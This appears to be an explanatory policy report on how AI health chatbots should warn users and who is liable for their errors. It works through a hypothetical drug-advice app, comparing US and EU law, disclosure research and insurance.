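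GPT-5.6 Luna, which answers most of Quillwort's questions, recommended seeing a professional in nearly every answer to patients and caregivers but almost never said that it wasn't a doctor. The researchers also used Luna to classify the answers, and it detected such recommendations somewhat more often than human coders did. They tested the models without a system prompt, so Quillwort's own instructions might change the result.

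Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer suited to the seriousness of the question, but they measured how often disclaimers appeared, not whether reading them made anyone safer. In *But it sounded confident*, disclaimers only modestly affected people's willingness to seek a second opinion, and the effect depended heavily on the medical scenario. If every answer also advises users to see a doctor, that advice doesn't help them decide which answers to check.

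### Where the notice appears

A deployer can also keep a developer's warning but move it to a place where it does little to help users. ChatGPT shows a notice below its text box that it can make mistakes. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) describes a university's own-brand chatbot that showed a warning about hallucinations on the login page but not in the chat. A student might rely on an invented reference days after last seeing the warning.

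Search engines raise the same issue, since many people who read an AI summary never chose to use a chatbot. Schwartz (2026) reported in October, in *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews*, that Google's desktop site had omitted the "AI Overview" label from some summaries, while the mobile version kept it. In August, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* that Google had also begun to expand some summaries automatically. Expansion would let users see a warning at the end of a collapsed summary without clicking, but it also pushes down the ordinary search results, which a careful reader would use to check the summary.

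Direct evidence on where to place a disclaimer is poor. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short texts with a disclaimer at the top, at the end in plain or bold type, or nowhere. Placement made no significant difference to how much people thought the disclaimer had influenced them. But they rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average even when there was no disclaimer, so the ratings are a weak measure of its effect. Some participants trusted the AI more because they took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. A larger study would be needed to test how common that reaction is.

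### The case against mandated disclosure

The American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider have long argued that laws requiring disclosure seldom help anyone. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, they reviewed such laws in consumer credit, medical consent and other fields, and concluded that the laws fail to inform people or improve their decisions, and often hurt those they should protect. They blame the politics of passing these laws, the incentives of the companies that have to comply, and people's limited ability to use the information. Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) ask policymakers to decide which problems need regulation and then look for a response that would help. For Quillwort, that might mean requiring a pharmacist to review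 advice on doses instead of requiring a sentence about errors.

The Regulatory Review ran a series of essays on the subject, including a reply that points to successful disclosure laws. Another essay argues that the two professors overreach by ignoring the many cases in which disclosure seems to work. A third accepts that disclosure is failing but blames weak regulation, which lets companies use fine print to take advantage of consumers.

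The trials on AI support part of each position. A banner announcing that a chatbot is AI had no measurable effect, as Ben-Shahar and Schneider would predict. But "cannot be fixed" seems too strong, since three words expressing doubt at the start of an answer helped people reject wrong medical information. A law can prescribe a banner much more easily than doubt in the right places, because lawmakers don't know which answers are doubtful. Kim and colleagues ask regulators to wait for more research before imposing blanket requirements on expressing uncertainty. A law could instead require companies to show that their notices work, and leave the wording to them.

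### What Quillwort should show

Quillwort should first find out where its errors are. Suppose its tests show that 20 of every 1,000 answers contain a serious error, and that 14 of those 20 are in a group of 100 answers, mostly about combining medicines. If a general warning under the chat box led people to check 50 of the 1,000 answers at random, they would find about one serious error. They would find about seven if a warning on the 100 riskier answers led them to check 50 of those instead.

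Marking some answers as doubtful might lead users to assume the unmarked ones are safe, although six of the errors would be among them. Kim and colleagues saw no sign of this. People who had seen doubt on some answers did about as well as the control group, or better, on unmarked wrong answers. But participants saw only eight questions, so they had little time to develop the habit.

People also seem to prefer specific warnings. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) disliked phrases such as "AI can make mistakes", which they mostly knew already, and preferred a direct request to double-check. DeepSeek's Italian notice, which tells users to verify answers, partly meets this preference. Participants in *Safety Nudges* (2026), who tried a tool that shows warnings during chats, found it most helpful when it identified a particular problem and the stakes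 were high. One complained, "I wish this would highlight what part is a hallucination." Both studies recorded opinions, which may not match what people do.

Quillwort could combine these findings as follows, if its tests confirmed that combinations of medicines were its weak point.

| Situation | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| First use | "I'm an AI, not a doctor. I sometimes invent drug interactions." |
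| General question about a medicine | The answer, with a link to the passage in the official leaflet that supports it |
| Question about combining medicines | "I'm not sure about this, and I often get combinations wrong. Ask a pharmacist before you take both." |
| Question about one person's dose | "I can't work out your dose, but a pharmacist can", with a button to call one |
| Signs of an overdose | "Call emergency services now." |

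The link in the second row makes checking easier. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while people who saw sources relied less on wrong ones. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that users needn't distrust a chatbot to check its answers, since they can quickly compare them with another source. Quillwort should therefore offer the link and the button to everyone, including users who like the app. Those users may need them most, because *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that whether people check depends mainly on their prior trust in chatbots and hardly on the answer.

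The refusal to calculate a dose follows from OpenAI's rule on tailored advice. In an emergency, a disclaimer would only delay the instruction that matters. *MIRA* (2026), a test of medical answers, makes a similar distinction by not counting advice to seek urgent care for specific symptoms as a disclaimer. Quillwort could also borrow its check for whether an answer avoids the question, which is to delete every "consult your doctor" and see whether the rest still helps the user judge the medical question.

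Quillwort would also have to remove "sound confident" from its system prompt, or the model would receive contradictory instructions. Quillwort should be careful with a friendly tone too, since the warm chatbot in *The Decision to Verify* led people to agree with wrong answers more often.

Microsoft warns product builders that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises testing them with a product's actual users. Quillwort could show volunteers a mix of right and wrong answers, with and without the new wording, and record what they noticed, what they thought it meant, which answers they accepted and whether they pressed the button. It would need about 260 people in each group, judging one answer each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in checking from 23% to 34%, like the one Kim and colleagues saw. A single session couldn't show whether users still read the warning after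 months of seeing it, so Quillwort could also compare how often people call the pharmacist in their first week and in their third month.

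## Who is liable when a user was not told of a known limit?

Suppose OpenAI's documentation had warned that GPT-6 Astra often missed dangerous combinations of medicines, and Quillwort's staff read the warning but kept it off the store page and the chat window. A user who took a blood thinner then asked Dr Quill whether a common painkiller was safe. The app sent the question to Astra and confidently answered yes. The user was hospitalised with internal bleeding and had $300,000 in losses. The user could sue Quillwort, OpenAI or both, and the companies could then sue each other. The warning and the injury, like Quillwort, are invented.

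### Moffatt v. Air Canada and the claim against Quillwort

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot involves Air Canada. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days, though the answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused a refund.

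Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The company must have owed the customer a duty of care, made an untrue or misleading statement, and made it negligently. The customer must have reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

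Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal considered an airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada also said the correct rule was one click away, but it didn't explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.

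Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and would have paid $979.48 at the bereavement rate. The tribunal awarded the difference of $650.88 plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

Quillwort's position looks worse than Air Canada's. Both companies had a commercial relationship with the user and gave a false answer, but Quillwort had read a warning about this very failure, so it would struggle to show that it took reasonable care. It could argue that the warning was public on OpenAI's website, but a patient can hardly be expected to find another company's system card if a customer doesn't have to check a second page of the same company's site.

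The tribunal left open whether a disclaimer would have protected Air Canada, which tried to rely on its contract terms but never supplied the text. Quillwort could therefore still argue that nobody could reasonably rely on its app after reading the line "Not medical advice." The user would reply that the store page compared the app with their own doctor.

The decision also has limited authority, because it doesn't bind courts and neither side seems to have had an outside lawyer. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. That link to earlier law seems a better reason than the decision's authority to expect other courts to agree, because the principle that a company is responsible for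 what it tells customers is old. The case is little help with the claim against a developer, because no developer was a party and Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of technology the chatbot used.

### Was it enough for OpenAI to warn Quillwort?

OpenAI made no promise to this user, but American law generally requires a manufacturer to warn of dangers it knows or should know about, even when the person at risk has no contract with it. OpenAI did warn Quillwort, so the dispute would be about whether that was enough.

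Under the "learned intermediary" rule, which most American courts would apply to prescription drugs, a drug maker fulfils its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. Patients can't get the drug without a doctor. The doctor can understand a technical warning, knows the patient's history and owes the patient a duty of care.

Courts have made exceptions where those reasons don't apply. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Product Liability* (1998), a summary of the law that judges often follow, requires a direct warning to patients when the maker has reason to know that no health professional will be able to reduce the risk. Mass vaccination is the usual example. Massachusetts's highest court required direct warnings for contraceptive pills in 1985, partly because women took an active part in choosing them and saw a doctor only occasionally.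 In 1999, New Jersey's highest court refused to let a company rely on the rule when it had advertised its contraceptive implant to consumers.

A broader version of the rule applies outside medicine. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a supplier can leave the warning to a knowledgeable buyer only if the supplier actually and reasonably relies on the buyer to pass it on. Whether that reliance is reasonable depends on how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to warn people, and how feasible it is for the supplier to warn them directly.

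OpenAI would have trouble on all three points. Internal bleeding is a serious danger. Quillwort has no medical training and sells more subscriptions if it leaves out OpenAI's warnings, so it is much less reliable than a doctor at passing them on. OpenAI's terms don't require deployers to repeat its warnings, which makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that it relied on them to do so, and its traffic logs would contain a system prompt telling a "Dr Quill" to sound confident.

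AI differs from drugs most clearly on the last point, feasibility. A drug maker in the 1960s would have had to find every patient to warn them directly. OpenAI's model writes the answer the user reads, so OpenAI could train it to add a one-sentence warning whenever someone asks about combining medicines, at almost no cost per answer.

OpenAI would have some good replies. Quillwort's software could delete the sentence, and OpenAI can't tell from its logs whether a pharmacist reviews the answers. In a hospital's own system, the same sentence would waste the time of staff who already understand the risk. If warning the deployer never protected a developer from liability, some developers might stop their models from answering medical questions, and users would lose answers that are now mostly correct.

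These replies suggest that the rule should depend on who the intermediary is. A hospital whose pharmacists check the output is much like a prescribing doctor, so OpenAI should be able to leave the warning to it. For a small consumer app, a developer could put the warning in the model's answers by default and let deployers with qualified reviewers turn it off. If Quillwort then deleted the warning, OpenAI would have a much stronger defense. The traditional rule also fits open-weight models better, because their developers can't add a warning after release and a deployer can train the model to omit one.

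### American law on chatbots as products

A user can sue for ordinary negligence without showing that the app is a product. Strict product liability does require a product, but it spares the user from having to prove that the company designed the app carelessly. American courts have long hesitated to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous kind and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools.

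Dr Quill's answer consists of words, like the mushroom book, but the app generates it in response to one person's question, and that person uses it much as a pilot uses a chart.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida helped users by letting a product liability case over a chatbot app proceed. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI app, and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The judge allowed product liability claims over defects in the app but not over the ideas or expressions in its conversations. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of the app's underlying language model, which Garcia's claim treated as a component. This early ruling addressed only whether the allegations could support a claim, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial.

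Under that distinction, Quillwort's user should base the claim on the app's design: the missing notice, the instruction to sound confident, and the lack of a check against a list of known drug interactions. Quillwort could more easily defend the false sentence itself as expression. A claim against OpenAI would be harder to make than Garcia's claim against Google. A component maker is generally liable if the component is defective or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the product. OpenAI only sold access, so the user would probably have to prove that Astra was defective.

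In another ruling from the same month, a Georgia court dismissed a defamation claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The court did so partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist using it that it could make mistakes. The case concerned reputation rather than injury, and the journalist hadn't believed the story. Still, Quillwort couldn't make the same argument, because its user saw no such warning.

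California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That is the argument the tribunal thought Air Canada was making. The statute doesn't make anyone liable, and defendants may still dispute causation or foreseeability or argue that someone else is at fault, so Quillwort and OpenAI could still blame each other.

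In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal product liability claim against developers, including for inadequate warnings. It would also hold a deployer liable as a developer if the deployer substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Quillwort would argue that a system prompt is not a substantial modification, and OpenAI would argue that giving tailored medical advice against its policy is misuse. The bill might therefore make a breach of the developer's rules, which matters little to users today, a reason to hold the deployer liable. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a later bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, but its main concern is misuse such as cyberattacks.

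### What changes in the EU on December 9

A user in Germany could soon avoid some of these arguments. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and counts software as a product even when it is accessed through the cloud. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property, and lost or corrupted private data.

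It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so Moffatt's claim over a fare would fail under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

The Directive also excludes information, which could still defeat the user's claim. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction, but the court decided that wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Quillwort would argue that its answer was also just advice. The user could reply that a newspaper only carries words that someone has already written, while Dr Quill's software produces the dangerous answer when it runs. A court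 will have to decide the question, but the Directive partly supports the user. It names AI providers as manufacturers, and its preamble makes a company that designs a product capable of unexpected behavior liable for the harm that behavior causes.

If the user overcomes that objection, Quillwort counts as the manufacturer because it developed the app and sells it under its own name. OpenAI can be liable as the maker of a defective component, even an intangible one. If both are liable, their liability is joint and several, so the user can collect the whole $300,000 from either company and leave the two to divide it.

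### How store pages and warnings count under the Directive

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a court must consider how the company presented it. Calling an app "as reliable as your own doctor" would therefore raise the standard of safety it had to meet, as well as mislead customers. A store page that called the app a source of general information would set a lower standard.

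Warnings protect a company less under the Directive than under American law. According to the Directive's preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company can't escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". If Quillwort had copied OpenAI's warning onto the screen, it might still be liable for selling a health app that missed dangerous combinations. Quillwort therefore has a reason to fix the fault as well as disclose it, for instance by checking each answer against an established interaction database.

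OpenAI's warning to Quillwort would be even weaker protection, since the user never saw it. But a component maker can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product. OpenAI could point to the confident tone, the lack of a pharmacist and a use that its policy forbids. The user would answer that Astra missed the combination regardless of its tone, and that people will foreseeably ask a general-purpose model about medicines.

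Documenting a known failure also removes a defense. A manufacturer isn't liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This test is objective, so once OpenAI had documented the problem, neither company could use the defense, even if nobody at Quillwort had read the document. A developer would gain little here by not looking for failures, because the test is whether the defect was discoverable, and an outside researcher with API access could probably have found this one.

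Quillwort's disclaimer of liability would not affect the user's claim, because no contract can limit it. A court may reduce the award if the user was also at fault, perhaps for ignoring a clear instruction to ask a pharmacist, but Quillwort gave no such instruction.

### Getting the evidence

The companies hold the system prompt, the logs and the test results, while the user has only a hospital bill and perhaps a screenshot. Under the Directive, a user who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile or explain documents as well as hand them over. If it fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes the product was defective.

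Disclosure in a lawsuit could reveal the documentation that EU developers may give deployers in confidence. Trade secrets don't block disclosure, though a court can restrict who sees them. Quillwort would have to produce OpenAI's warning if it had a copy, along with any emails about omitting the warning. The Directive doesn't harmonize disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit, so a user who wanted OpenAI's test results might need to sue OpenAI too.

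The user must normally prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the link, even after disclosure, the user only has to show that it is likely, and the court then presumes it unless the company disproves it. The preamble mentions claims that would otherwise require explaining the inner workings of an AI system. For this user, OpenAI's warning would already be good evidence of the fault.

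### Which countries are ready

Member states must put the Directive into national law by December 9, 2026. It covers products placed on the market after December 8, a date corrected from December 9, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The firm's late-summer survey sorts the 27 countries as follows.

| Progress by late summer 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
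| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the Bundestag has since passed Germany's law implementing the Directive, in October, and that it applies from December 9. Other countries may have followed, but several will probably miss the deadline. Users in those countries would be in a weaker position, because a directive doesn't by itself give one private party a claim against another. Courts would have to apply the old national rules, interpreting them in line with the Directive as far as they could.

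Countries may not make the rules stricter or looser except where the Directive allows it. Even so, Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden had drafted an easier test for users who struggle to prove a complex case. Finland has also long rejected the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect, and will continue to do so.

Products already on sale stay under the old rules, which date from 1985. Quillwort's app was on the market before December 9, so an injury in January 2027 might fall under those rules. But a software update that substantially modifies a product makes it a new one. Routine fixes wouldn't qualify, but a new feature that calculated doses probably would if it added a risk that Quillwort hadn't originally considered. OpenAI released Astra in September, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI's liability for a later app would depend on the date of the model or of the app.

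The EU planned a second law for claims that depend on fault, which might have helped people with financial losses. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law. In an October 2026 debate, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly regulates companies' conduct and gives injured users no general right to compensation.

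### Who pays in the end

A judgment determines what the user can collect, but contracts and insurance often shift the cost to someone else. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, Quillwort had to cover claims against OpenAI that arose from Quillwort's app. The Directive bars contracts from limiting the user's rights but leaves companies largely free to divide the cost between themselves. It specially protects only small software suppliers, which can ask the company using their component to waive any claim against them. Quillwort is small, but this protection doesn't help it because it is the customer here.

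Insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury caused by generative AI from a company's general liability policy, the policy a small business would expect to cover a claim like this one. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for other business policies that extends to a company's statements about AI. Both exclusions apply whether or not the company described its product accurately.

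Whether Quillwort gains financially from an honest warning depends on who bears the loss. Suppose it has a 10% chance each year of facing one $300,000 claim, and a clear warning about combinations would halve that chance but cost $10,000 in lost sales. The warning would reduce the expected loss by 5% of $300,000, or $15,000 a year, so it is worth giving overall, but Quillwort itself may save much less if others bear part of the loss.

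| Arrangement | Quillwort's yearly saving from the warning | Does the warning pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer charges every health app the same premium | $0 | No |
| Insurer sets the premium by tested risk | About $15,000 | Yes |
| No insurance, and Quillwort can pay in full | $15,000 | Yes |
| No insurance, and Quillwort has only $60,000 | $3,000 | No |
| OpenAI agrees to cover the claim | $0 | No |

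These figures ignore legal fees and the insurer's profit. They suggest that an exclusion encourages accurate product claims only from companies that can pay for their mistakes. A company with $60,000 can't lose more than that, so it has little reason to spend $10,000 on avoiding a $300,000 liability claim.

The EU's joint liability puts some of that pressure on the developer. If Quillwort paid $60,000 and went bankrupt, a user with a valid claim against both companies could collect the other $240,000 from OpenAI. OpenAI's indemnity from Quillwort would then be worthless. That would give OpenAI more reason to supervise its poorest customers, for instance by requiring them to carry insurance. In a country where the user could sue only Quillwort, the user would lose the $240,000.

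Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI errors, which could come closer to the second row of the table. Armilla, a startup working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began offering a policy in 2025 that pays when an AI product performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Quillwort would have to test its app to buy such a policy, and could then publish the measured error rate. But the policy wouldn't have covered this injury, because the app had missed dangerous combinations from the start. Hiding OpenAI's warning from the insurer wouldn't have helped either, since insurers can generally refuse to pay a company that concealed an important risk when it applied.
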